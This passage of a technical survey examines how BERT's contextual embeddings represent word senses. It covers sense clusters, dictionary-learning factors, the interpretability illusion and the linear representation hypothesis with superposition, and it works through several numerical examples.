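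The error rate of 2.43% looks low for a classifier that scored 71.1 elsewhere. One reason is that it only has to choose between two senses. Another is that each centroid averaged all the occurrences with that sense, apparently including the one under test, which gives separate sentences the same unfair advantage as in the noise example. This advantage could have caused some of the difference between the two conditions. However, joining a random sentence instead did not change the ratios, so the other sense of the word must have caused most of the shift.

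Coenen and colleagues concluded that a token absorbs meaning indiscriminately from its neighbours, even those in an unrelated statement. Most occurrences moved only part of the way toward the other sense's centroid and kept their original sense. An occurrence can therefore lie between two centroids, at least in artificial sentences, which is hard to reconcile with the view that BERT assigns each occurrence one sense from a list.

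### Whether there are gaps between the senses

Neither the plots nor the classification scores prove that a word's senses form clusters in the ordinary sense, which are dense groups of points with sparser areas around them. Later papers nevertheless often treat the clusters as established. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022), for instance, cites Wiedemann and colleagues for the claim that BERT's embeddings form clusters based on word senses.

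UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points in the plane so that linked points stay close and others move apart. It also adjusts for local density, so a loose group can look as compact as a tight one. A region only somewhat sparse in the original space can therefore become an empty gap in the plot. t-SNE can exaggerate gaps in a similar way.

In *How does BERT capture semantics?*, Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher (2020) plotted the occurrences of "run" with UMAP and with principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the points onto the directions in which they vary most. They cite the PCA plot as a counterexample to the idea that senses are clearly distinct. PCA can mislead in the opposite way to UMAP, by hiding any gap that lies along a direction with little variation.

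A nearest-centroid classifier can also label every point correctly when there is no gap between the classes. If points are evenly spaced along a line from 0 to 1, with one label on the left half and another on the right, the centroids are at 0.25 and 0.75, and every point is nearest to the centroid of its own class.

When two equally large groups have the same bell-shaped spread, their combined density dips in the middle only if their centroids are more than two standard deviations apart. At exactly two standard deviations, a classifier that assigns each point to the nearest centroid is right 84% of the time. An accuracy below 84% is therefore compatible with a single peak and no gap between the groups.

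Yenicelik and colleagues tested for regions and for gaps separately. To test for regions, they trained a linear classifier on BERT's last-layer vectors for up to 500 occurrences of each word, and used cross-validation to test it on unseen occurrences. They first reduced the vectors with PCA so that the classifier couldn't succeed merely because the vectors had so many dimensions. For the two most common senses of "was", "one" and "is", the average accuracy was 80% with 20 dimensions and 89% with 100. So the senses occupy different regions, but these accuracies are too close to 84% to settle whether there is a gap.

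To test for gaps, Yenicelik and colleagues gave the occurrences to five clustering algorithms without the labels. With default settings, none of the algorithms found distinct clusters. The researchers then tuned the settings over 300 trials and measured agreement with WordNet by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. The highest score found during tuning was 0.457, below the 0.7 they considered necessary for a significant overlap. They concluded that BERT's semantic regions merge into one another without gaps.

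Yenicelik and colleagues' example for "arms" complicates this conclusion. The algorithm put the weapons sense in one group but split the body-part sense into three, with sentences about handcuffed arms, a loving embrace and the robotic arms of a spacecraft. They describe the three groups as differing in sentiment, although the robotic arms are arguably another sense.

The index penalises such divisions heavily. If a word has 300 occurrences with one sense and 100 with another, and an algorithm divides them into four groups of 100 that each contain only one sense, the index is only 0.33. A low value can therefore mean that the clusters are finer than WordNet's senses, rather than that they mix senses. The failure of the default settings is better evidence against clear gaps.

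*Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (2024) points out that Yenicelik and colleagues examined only the last layer. That choice probably doesn't explain their result, because Coenen and colleagues' classifier did best on the last layer.

Yenicelik and colleagues also concluded that meaning is intertwined with syntax and sentiment. BERT could still represent meaning and syntax in separate subspaces. If two subspaces are at right angles, the squared distance between two points is the sum of their squared distances in each. A clustering algorithm that uses the full distance would therefore mix meaning with syntax even if BERT stored them separately.

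### A shift that has nothing to do with meaning

Sentence position also affects the distance between embeddings. BERT trains on pairs of sentences and adds a segment vector to each token to mark whether it belongs to the first or the second. Mickus and colleagues show algebraically that the skip connections carry part of this vector through to the last layer. This shifts all the tokens in a sentence in a direction that depends only on the sentence's position in the pair.

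To measure the shift, Mickus and colleagues ran pairs of consecutive sentences from a collection of books through BERT-large. For each word, they averaged its embeddings in first sentences and, separately, in second sentences, then compared how far the embeddings in each group lay from the two averages. The embeddings were always closer to their own group's average, and they reported that the difference was significant.

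This comparison had only one possible result, because the average of a set is the point with the smallest mean squared distance to its members. Using another sample's average instead increases the mean squared distance by the squared distance between the two averages, which is positive even when the samples differ only by chance. Chance differences are smaller for frequent words, which is the pattern Mickus and colleagues found.

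A separate test gives better evidence. It represented each sentence by the sum of its token vectors and compared the similarity of two sentences with human ratings. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.48 when BERT received the sentences separately and 0.36 when it received them together. On another, it fell from 0.59 to 0.37. The segment vectors may not be the only cause, because joint input also lets information from one sentence affect the token vectors of the other.

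Such a shift could split one sense of a word into two clusters that differ only in sentence position. Studies that run each sentence separately avoid this. The shift is also an example of a direction that the model adds to every word in the same way and that doesn't encode the word's meaning.

Mickus and colleagues also tested whether each word's occurrences form a distinct cluster among those of all other words. About 26% of tokens had embeddings closer to the average for another word or word piece than to the average for their own. Words with more dictionary definitions had looser clusters, as expected if different senses spread out, but many tokens of words with only one sense were also closer to another word's average.

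### Related senses and unrelated senses

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all senses alike. The two main senses of "bank" are unrelated (homonymy), while the animal and meat senses of "chicken" are related (polysemy). WordNet lists senses without recording which are related.

Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, asked 105 students to arrange the senses of words on a canvas, with related senses close together. For 32 words, they compared the distances between senses on the canvas with the distances between the sense centroids in BERT-base. The rank correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.06 for random arrangements. Unrelated senses were reliably further apart than related ones in both the students' arrangements and BERT. For "table", the furniture and meal-setting senses were close together, and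 the data sense was further away.

Classifiers trained to tell senses apart had an average F1 score of 0.992 for unrelated pairs of senses and 0.752 for related ones. In the bell-curve example, an accuracy of 99.2% would put the centroids almost five standard deviations apart, with a clear gap between the groups, while 75.2% would put them about 1.4 apart, with no dip between them. The real distances between related senses may be larger, since some classifiers were trained on as few as ten examples of a sense. Nair and colleagues also decided themselves which pairs counted as related. Still, the difference is large enough that the plots of "bank" and the continuous regions of Yenicelik and colleagues could both be accurate for different cases.

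The students' judgements also correlated more strongly with how often the classifiers confused two senses (0.65) than with the distance between the senses' centroids (0.52) on the same words. Nair and colleagues suggest that some dimensions matter more than others for telling a word's senses apart, and that cosine distance over all dimensions does not reflect this. They caution that the classifiers had the advantage of training on sense labels.

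Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, wrote short sentences for 28 nouns, each meant to bring out one sense. "Newspaper", for example, could be an organisation that fires its editor, an object that gets wet, or content that isn't very interesting. People rated how similar a noun's meanings were in pairs of sentences, from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.89 for the same sense, 0.73 for related senses and 0.17 for unrelated ones. The average cosine similarities in the last layer of BERT-large had the same order, at 0.79, 0.72 and 0.44.

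BERT-large's similarities, computed from the sum of its last four layers, correlated at 0.69 with the ratings. An earlier study by Haber and Poesio had found a correlation of only 0.21 for BERT-base. They attribute the improvement partly to more and cleaner data and partly to the addition of unrelated senses, which are easy to rank as least similar. The 0.69 figure therefore overstates how well BERT ranks related senses against each other.

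Clustering the embeddings clearly separated "magazine" as a store for ammunition or goods from "magazine" as a publication. It also separated some related senses, including animals and their meat. It consistently put others in the wrong groups, such as "beer" or "wine" for the drink and for its container. Sentences about a newspaper's content were split between the groups for the organisation and the object.

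*Shades of meaning* (2023) found the same contrast with two words. BERT's vectors for "bark", whose senses are unrelated, formed tight, well-separated clusters, while those for "shade" formed diffuse, overlapping ones. Concreteness was another factor in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023), which predicted human-interpretable features from BERT's embeddings and found that the senses of concrete words separated more clearly than those of abstract words.

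*Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2024) points out that BERT has no special mechanism for either kind of ambiguity. If attention changes a word's vector by adding many small contributions from the context, unrelated senses could end up far apart because their contexts differ in many ways, while related senses could overlap because their contexts differ in only a few.

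## First attempts to find directions inside BERT's clusters, 2021

If attention changes a word's vector by adding contributions from the context, it might be possible to learn a shared set of contributions and write every contextual embedding as a sum of a few of them. Yun, Chen and colleagues tried this with BERT-base in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They cite the 2019 plots of sense clusters as evidence that BERT's vectors depend on context, but their method comes from the work on static word vectors. Two of them, Yubei Chen and Bruno Olshausen, had also worked on Zhang and colleagues' 2019 study of those vectors.

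### One dictionary for all layers

Yun and colleagues assume that each contextual embedding $x$ is a sum of atoms, which they call *transformer factors*, plus a small error:

$$x = \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots + \alpha_m\phi_m + \epsilon$$

No strength $\alpha_i$ may be negative, and there are more factors than the 768 dimensions of the vectors. To find the strengths, they minimise

$$\tfrac12\Big|x - \sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big|^2 + \lambda\sum_i \alpha_i$$

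The second term penalises large strengths and sets most of them to zero. The number of active factors can vary between occurrences of a word, whereas each word had at most five discourse atoms. The algorithm alternates between finding the strengths and adjusting the factors. The adjustment gives less weight to frequent words, because words like "the" would otherwise dominate the dictionary.

A factor's strength can't be negative, so the factor is either present to some degree or absent. By contrast, values along the direction between two centroids, measured from the midpoint, are positive for one sense and negative for the other.

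Yun and colleagues learned one dictionary of directions from the vectors of all layers together. They reasoned that skip connections carry forward whatever a layer adds, so a direction that appears at layer 2 should still be present at layer 8. To check, they averaged each direction's 1,000 largest strengths at every layer. The averages changed smoothly from layer to layer. Some peaked early and faded slowly, while others rose towards the later layers. The individual coordinates of the vectors showed no such pattern.

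### Factor 30 and the word "left"

Using a single dictionary for all layers makes it possible to follow the same direction through the network. At layer 0, the strongest examples of factor 30 include different senses of "left", such as a man who left his family, the left wing of a party and a left hand, because the vectors there contain no information from the surrounding words. At layer 2, most of the strongest examples are about departing, though "what was left of this tropical depression" is also among them. By layer 4, according to Yun and colleagues, all of the strongest examples mean "leaving, exiting".

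They then used the Brown corpus, in which annotators had labelled every word with its part of speech. At layer 0, the average strength of factor 30 was the same whether "left" was a verb or not. A difference appeared at layer 2 and grew by layer 4, where a threshold on the factor's strength separated verb from non-verb uses almost completely. The table compares a logistic regression classifier that uses only the factor's strength with two part-of-speech taggers.

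| Method for deciding whether "left" is a verb | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tagger (averaged perceptron) | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Strength of factor 30 at layer 4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

The comparison favours factor 30, because its classifier only had to classify "left", while the taggers have to label every word. Its 0.2-point lead over BERT could also be chance. Still, a classifier with one input has only a weight and a threshold to adjust, so it can't overfit the way a probe with 768 weights can. Yun and colleagues learned the direction without labels, and it separates the two groups well.

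However, the two groups are parts of speech, not senses. The verb "leave" can mean to depart, to bequeath or to put something in a certain state. Yun and colleagues list 15 strong examples for layer 4, including a man who "left everything to his son", a story "left unfinished" and a government that "left thousands unemployed". Factor 30 therefore seems to mark the verb "left" in general, not just the sense of departing.

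### Factors for one word and factors for many

Factor 30 may still be only the centre of the cluster for the verb "left", in which case it would explain nothing about other words. One could test this by checking whether it also responds to "departed" or "exited". Yun and colleagues don't report its strength for any synonym, and all 15 of their examples for it are uses of "left". Their examples for other early factors are more varied.

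| Factor | Label given by Yun and colleagues | The 15 examples at layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Mind", the part of a person that thinks | 14 contain "mind", one has "a memory in your head" |
| 16 | "Park" as a name | All contain "park", including a theme park |
| 30 | "Left", meaning departed | All contain "left", including an inheritance |
| 33 | "Light" that makes things visible | All contain "light", including a light-brown car and a light-industrial building |
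| 47 | Plants | All contain "tree", "trees", "plant" or "plants" |

Yun and colleagues conclude that the top words for each early factor have a single sense by layer 4, but the examples for "park" and "light" contradict this. Each of these two factors seems to represent the word more than any of its senses. Factor 2 may be connected to meaning, since "head" in the odd example stands for the mind. Only factor 47 clearly covers different words with related meanings, which is the evidence needed to support the claim about directions.

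Factors that peak later in the network are better at capturing something beyond a single word or sense. The examples for factor 42, described as "something unfortunate happened", include a broken foot, typhus, a ship's fire and a goalkeeper's flu. Those for factor 50 involve renewal, with words such as "revamped", "redesigned" and "overhauled". Yun and colleagues checked the 200 strongest examples at several layers. For factor 42, 94% matched the description at layer 4 and 100% at layers 6, 8 and 10. For factor 50, the share rose from 74.5% to 100%. Many sentences would fit factor 42's description, but no single word or sense accounts for its examples.

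A later factor, number 35, also shows the graded response expected of a feature direction. It responds to strings of adjectives, as in a review that calls an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". Its strength is 9.5 for this example, 9.2 with other positive adjectives, 8.2 with negative ones, 6.2 with neutral ones like "electronic", and zero for an unrelated sentence. Yun and colleagues describe the pattern as consecutive adjectives, but the lower score for neutral adjectives suggests that the factor also reflects praise or criticism.

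Listing only the strongest examples of each factor may make some factors look narrower than they are. If factor 30 had a strength of 10 for "left" and 4 for "departed", the list would contain only "left".

On the other hand, the penalty on strengths can produce factors that really are specific to one word. Suppose that the dictionary has two shared atoms, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that "left" often has the vector (3, 4). The shared atoms reproduce it with strengths of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. An atom in the same direction as the vector, (0.6, 0.8), needs a strength of only 5. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty, so the dictionary will tend to include the special atom if the word is common enough to justify one. A one-word factor therefore doesn't show that BERT lacks shared directions for that word.

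### The same direction in four collections of text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found a more serious problem with lists of top examples. A single direction can seem to have a clear meaning in one collection of text and a completely different one in another. Six of the seven researchers had also worked on the 2019 plots of BERT's sense clusters.

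The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT-base. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT adds a marker to the start of each input, and the researchers used the marker's vector in the last layer to represent the sentence. They examined some directions that were *neurons*, or single coordinates of the vector, and others that were random. For each direction, they listed the ten sentences from one collection whose vectors had the highest dot products with it.

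For example, the top sentences for neuron 221 follow a different pattern in each dataset. The Quora sentences are questions about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences begin with a date and describe events, such as talks about a new football stadium. In the sentences from novels, characters pull documents or business cards out of briefcases and pockets.

To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether these were top examples or a random selection.

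| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a coherent list of top examples is weak evidence that a direction has any special role in the model. This applies to many of the factors found by Yun and colleagues, who didn't compare their lists with lists for random directions. Factor 30 has better support because it also distinguished uses of "left" in a separate annotated corpus.

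Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to how sentences are arranged in the space. The collections occupy different regions, and a linear classifier could distinguish most of them. Within a region, nearby sentences tend to have similar content, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to come from a few small neighbourhoods and have something in common.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose that Quora questions about exams lie around (1, 5) and those about songs around (3, 5), while Wikipedia sentences about animals lie around (1, −5) and those about stadiums around (3, −5). Among the Quora questions, moving right leads from exams to songs, so the horizontal direction is a usable measure of "about songs" there. In the Wikipedia region, the same movement leads from animals to stadiums.

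The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others accounted for 48% of the top examples in that collection, but the illusion persisted without them, and even without the furthest 10%. The number of patterns found also depended on the annotator, ranging from 0.56 per direction for one person to 1.6 for another.

### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept. A *global* concept has a direction along which sentences with the concept become more common from any starting point. A *dataset-level* concept has such a direction only within the region that a dataset's sentences occupy, like "about songs" in the example above. A *local* concept forms a cluster of similar sentences but has no direction along which it becomes steadily more common.

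Under the direction claim, a feature direction would be global, with the same meaning from any starting point. This is a harder requirement than separating a sense cluster from other clusters with a flat boundary, since such boundaries are easy to find in 768 dimensions. A sense cluster on its own is only evidence of a local concept, even if it can be separated this way.

To look for global concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues took 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in each collection. They divided each collection's sentences into five equal groups by the value of a neuron, and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance.

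Only 1.6% of pairs rose steadily in all four collections or fell steadily in all four, though this is far more than the roughly 0.06% expected if the four results were independent. The tokens that changed most consistently included quotation marks, "can", "is", "was" and "she", so some global directions probably relate to grammar or style. The drop from over 20% to 1.6% suggests that many directions have only a regional meaning, but it overstates the effect because a token with 100 occurrences has only about 20 in each group, and random variation could easily disturb the order in at least one collection.

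Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether the patterns that annotators found come from local neighbourhoods. They compared each top sentence's similarity to the other top sentences with its similarity to its nearest neighbours. The two sets of similarities overlapped more for directions that annotators found meaningful (a score of 0.026) than for meaningless ones (0.010). The difference was statistically significant, but both scores are low on a scale from 0 to 1.

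The researchers acknowledge that this test can't show whether a neighbourhood is coherent because of a local concept or a global one. They argue that if a direction's meaning changes between collections, a global concept can't be responsible. But the meaning could also change because the direction mixes several global concepts, a possibility they raise elsewhere in the paper. Suppose that "about songs" has the direction (1, 0), "begins with a date" has (0, 1) and a neuron has (0.7, 0.7). The neuron responds to both features, so its top examples will be about songs in a collection with few dates and will begin with dates in a collection with few songs, even though the features' directions are the same in both collections.

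Superposition would make such mixtures common, because a model with more features than dimensions can't have a separate neuron for each feature. The illusion is therefore a good reason to distrust interpretations of single neurons, but not strong evidence against feature directions. A stronger test would learn directions from varied text and check each of them in separate collections. If even these directions changed meaning, the regional explanation would be more convincing. Later models with separate directions for each region build on that explanation. The results also concern whole sentences in the last layer, so they aren't direct evidence of how BERT represents the senses of "bank".

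### Clusters as BERT's own concepts

Other researchers treated the clusters themselves, rather than directions, as the concepts that BERT has learned. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped the contextual embeddings of about 210,000 tokens from news articles. Their algorithm starts with every embedding in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance. They stopped at 1,000 clusters for each layer.

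Annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. Many clusters did not match standard linguistic categories. Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, meaning that at least 90% of their tokens shared it, and only 4% matched a WordNet category by the same criterion. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and a neighbouring cluster contained decimals used for sums of money. Dalvi and colleagues did not show annotators random groups for comparison, but Bolukbasi and colleagues' figure of 14% for random sentences suggests that such groups would have scored much lower.

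These clusters group different words together, so most are not sense clusters. To save memory, Dalvi and colleagues also left out every token that occurred more than ten times, which would exclude many common ambiguous words. But the same method can separate uses of one word. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) used it and found clusters for different facets of "trump".

The clusters also had irregular shapes, and Dalvi and colleagues got inaccurate results when they assigned new tokens to the nearest centroid. A logistic regression classifier, which uses flat boundaries, worked better, with a precision of 75% on held-out data. A direction can therefore help to recognise a cluster even when its centroid doesn't.

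Two standard methods for selecting the number of clusters gave unreliable results, so the number was a matter of judgement. With fewer clusters, the percentages and sums of money would merge into one cluster of decimal numbers. Annotators examined 187 pairs of neighbouring clusters and judged that 142 (76%) would form a meaningful group if combined, so there is no obvious level of detail at which the list of concepts is complete.

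The annotators labelled one cluster as capitalised, proper nouns, people, surnames and German, and reused most of these labels for other clusters. This suggests that a long list of clusters could reduce to a shorter list of shared properties. If these properties were feature directions, the difference between the centroids of German and British surnames should resemble the difference between the centroids of German and British place names. Dalvi and colleagues did not test this, and shared labels alone don't show that BERT uses shared directions.

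## Features as directions and the clusters they would produce, 2022–2024

Dalvi and colleagues' annotators gave labels such as "surname" and "German" to more than one of BERT's clusters. A model with one direction for each of these properties would produce such clusters by adding the directions together. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed that neural networks in general represent their inputs this way, and the proposal became known as the *linear representation hypothesis*. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

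### Why features might be directions

Elhage and colleagues divide the hypothesis into two properties. *Decomposability* means that an activation breaks down into features whose meanings do not depend on the values of other features. *Linearity* means that each feature has its own direction. They consider decomposability more important because it lets researchers study part of a representation without understanding all of it at once.

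Elhage and colleagues base their argument for linearity on how neurons compute. A neuron takes the dot product of its input with its weights, so its output grows as the input aligns with those weights. If one layer represents a feature as a direction, a neuron in the next layer can select that feature in a single step. Other formats could take several layers to decode, and they suspect that these formats are generally inefficient. They present this argument as an intuition, not a proof.

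Part of their evidence comes from static word vectors. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if the vectors had directions for gender and royalty. Such arithmetic fails on many other analogies. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one called BATS.

### Storing more features than dimensions

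At most 768 directions in BERT-base can be at right angles to one another, but texts have far more properties than that. Superposition relies on directions that are only nearly at right angles, and the number of these grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The overlap between them can be small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a classical lower bound on the largest overlap. With 10,000 directions in 768 dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine similarity of 0.035 or more, ignoring the sign.

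Overlap causes *interference*, in which one active feature distorts the readings for others, as "water" did for "money" in the earlier two-dimensional example. To find out when a network gives features overlapping directions despite this interference, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. Errors on some features counted more than errors on others. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

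Shi and colleagues work through the simplest case, two features on a single line. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. A decoder interprets a positive number as the first feature, a negative number as the second and zero as neither, so it fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature is independently present 5% of the time, both are present 0.25% of the time. The expected squared error is then 0.005, compared with 0.05 for a network that stores one feature and always treats the other as absent.

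This decoder treats positive and negative numbers differently, so it is not linear. The best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a similar network with equally important features. It distinguishes partial representation, in which some features overlap and the network drops others, from full representation, in which the network keeps them all. These results all come from networks that receive features as separate inputs and combine them with a matrix, so their hidden vectors are sums of directions by construction. The results show that superposition can work and that training can produce it, but they do not show that BERT's features are directions. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

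### Subspace, measurement and intervention

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three ideas that researchers had called "linear representation". For gender, the *subspace* idea is that the differences between "woman" and "man" and between "queen" and "king" lie along the same line. The *measurement* idea is that a linear probe can read gender from an activation. The *intervention* idea is that adding a vector changes the gender of the output and nothing else.

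Park and colleagues connect these ideas in the last layer of a left-to-right model. The model turns the text so far, $x$, into a context vector $\lambda(x)$, and it has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word $y$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$. Dividing one probability by another removes the constant of proportionality, so

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

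The subspace idea implies the measurement idea. If all pairs of female and male words differ along one direction, then the dot product of the context vector with that direction measures gender for every pair, up to a scale that depends on the pair.

Intervention requires a vector on the context side, such as the difference between the vectors for "She is the monarch of England," and "He is the monarch of England,". Park and colleagues prove that adding a suitable vector raises the odds of female words over male ones. It does not change the odds for any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the next word is English or French. They call such concepts *causally separable*.

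The context-side vector and the word-side vector need not point in the same direction. They do coincide under a *causal inner product*, which replaces the ordinary dot product and puts causally separable concepts at right angles. Park and colleagues estimated such an inner product from the spread of the word vectors in LLaMA-2, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model. They found directions for gender, translation, plurality and several other concepts, but Lee and colleagues point out that they found none for the relation between a part and its whole.

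The right angles themselves are weak evidence. Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that random vectors also become nearly orthogonal in many dimensions, and that rescaling by the spread of the word vectors can strengthen the effect. They stress that the theorems apply only to the last layer. Experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and nobody has explained this mismatch yet.

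### Several hypotheses under one name

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims. The table applies their four versions to the feature "finance".

| Version | Claim about "finance" |
|---|---|
| Displacement | Changing the context from rivers to finance shifts "bank" and "deposit" by the same vector |
| Decoding | A linear probe can read "finance" from an activation |
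| Superposition | The whole activation is a sum of feature vectors, and "finance" is one of them |
| Subspace | "Finance" occupies a line, a plane or a larger subspace |

Displacements and probes are easy to confuse because both are lists of 768 numbers, but they change differently when the activations are rescaled. If we triple the first coordinate of every activation, the first coordinate of every displacement also triples, while a probe's first weight has to shrink to a third to give the same reading. Using a probe's weights as a vector to add to activations therefore requires an extra assumption about how to measure angles.

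Yao and colleagues find a related ambiguity in research on why models refuse requests. One group of researchers added a refusal vector to activations, an intervention whose effect depends on the vector's length. They also removed the activations' component along that vector, which depends only on the line the vector lies on. Both interventions worked, and the researchers reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction.

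For the superposition version, Shi and colleagues refine the distinction between reading a feature and showing that the model uses it. Decoding a feature's value does not identify its direction, and even a successful intervention does not establish whether the feature explains behaviour in cases researchers haven't examined.

### Four clusters for "bank"

A small example shows what clusters the occurrences of one word would form if activations are sums of feature directions. It uses four unit vectors at right angles: $W$ for the word "bank", $F$ for finance, $R$ for rivers and $S$ for being the subject of a verb. The activation for each occurrence is the sum of $4W$, either $3F$ or $3R$ depending on the word's sense, and $2S$ if the word is a subject. The four combinations of sense and subject status are equally common.

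| Example | Vector |
|---|---|
| She called the bank. | $4W+3F$ |
| The bank raised its rates. | $4W+3F+2S$ |
| They sat on the bank. | $4W+3R$ |
| The bank was muddy. | $4W+3R+2S$ |

The occurrences form four clusters, each a single point because the example has no other features. Clusters that share a sense but differ in grammar are 2 apart. Clusters that share grammar but differ in sense are $\sqrt{3^2+3^2}=4.24$ apart, and those that differ in both are $\sqrt{3^2+3^2+2^2}=4.69$ apart.

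Suppose we run k-means with two clusters. If it groups the occurrences by sense, the finance centroid is $4W+3F+S$ and every finance occurrence is at distance 1 from it. The same holds for the river sense, so the mean squared distance is 1. If it groups them by grammar, the centroid of the non-subjects is $4W+1.5F+1.5R$, and the mean squared distance is $1.5^2+1.5^2=4.5$. K-means minimises the mean squared distance, so it separates the occurrences by sense.

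If being a subject adds $6S$ instead of $2S$, the grouping by sense has a mean squared distance of 9, while the grouping by grammar still has 4.5. K-means now separates subjects from non-subjects, although the finance and river features are as strong as before. It switches once the grammatical gap exceeds 4.24, the gap between the senses. A model can therefore have a clear direction for each sense and still produce clusters that do not match dictionary senses, like those that Yenicelik and colleagues found.

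A model's predictions do not even determine which gap is larger in the last layer. Park and colleagues point out that one can stretch all context vectors along some direction and shrink the word vectors to match, without changing any probability. Tripling $S$ on the context side would turn $2S$ into $6S$ and change the clusters but not the predictions. But according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a 2024 theorem shows that, under certain conditions, some linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none.

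### What the centroids contain

The finance centroid, $4W+3F+S$, has a cosine similarity of 0.59 with the finance direction and 0.78 with the direction for the word "bank", so a finance detector based on the centroid would mostly detect "bank".

Subtracting the river centroid helps because it removes $W$ and $S$, leaving $3F-3R$, the direction that the nearest-centroid classifier uses to separate the senses. The cosine similarity of this vector with $F$ is still only 0.71, because half of its squared length comes from $R$. Adding it to an activation would increase the finance feature and reduce the river feature. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes a similar problem with the method of Park and colleagues, in which contrasting pairs alone may not isolate the intended concept.

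In the example, one of the four clusters stands for "bank as a lender and the subject of a verb". This meaning is a combination of features and has no direction of its own. The cluster appears because each feature is either fully on or off, which leaves gaps between the combinations.

The number of clusters can therefore grow much faster than the number of features. Two independent on-off features give four clusters, and $m$ of them can give $2^m$, which is 1,024 for ten features and over a million for 20. With 20 features, a sample of 1,000 occurrences would have few repeated combinations, and a plot of them could look like one continuous cloud. Features that vary in strength would also fill the gaps between clusters, much as the number of deaths seemed to order the sentences within one of BERT's clusters for "die". The claim that features are directions is compatible with both the separate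 groups that researchers saw in 2019 and the continuous regions that others reported in 2020, so neither finding tests it.

The positions of the four centroids are more informative. The gap between subjects and non-subjects is $2S$ for both senses, so three of the centroids predict the fourth:

$$(4W+3F+2S)+(4W+3R)-(4W+3F)=4W+3R+2S$$

In other words, the centroids form a parallelogram. $F$ and $S$ need not be perpendicular. If their cosine similarity were 0.3, the two distances of 4.69 would become 4.29 and 5.06, but the equation would still hold. It would fail if the grammatical feature changed the vector differently for each sense. Even when it holds, a dictionary-learning algorithm might choose one atom for each cluster, because that can reduce the sum of the strengths.

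### One signed direction or two

The example assumes that finance and rivers have separate directions. The model could instead have a single direction $D=(F-R)/\sqrt{2}$, with positive values for finance and negative values for rivers. The two senses can be written as

$$3F = 1.5(F+R)+2.12D \quad\text{and}\quad 3R = 1.5(F+R)-2.12D$$

The term $1.5(F+R)$ is the same for both senses, so it can become part of the vector for the word "bank". The occurrences are in exactly the same places under either description, so collecting more sentences that use "bank" in either sense would not help to choose between the descriptions.

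Texts that involve both topics or neither can help distinguish two directions from one signed line. With two directions, the representation of a sentence about a loan to buy a canoe might contain $3F+3R$, while that of a sentence about a chair would contain neither feature. On a signed line, finance and rivers would cancel in the canoe sentence, giving it the same value as the chair sentence. A model in superposition might still use one line if few texts are about both topics. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, some pairs of features share a line by pointing in opposite directions.

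The method can also determine which directions are found. Park and colleagues (2023) define a concept by a contrast between two values, such as male and female, so they obtain one signed direction. The same procedure applied to "bank" would give $F-R$ even if the model had learned separate directions for finance and rivers.

### Testing a direction on other words

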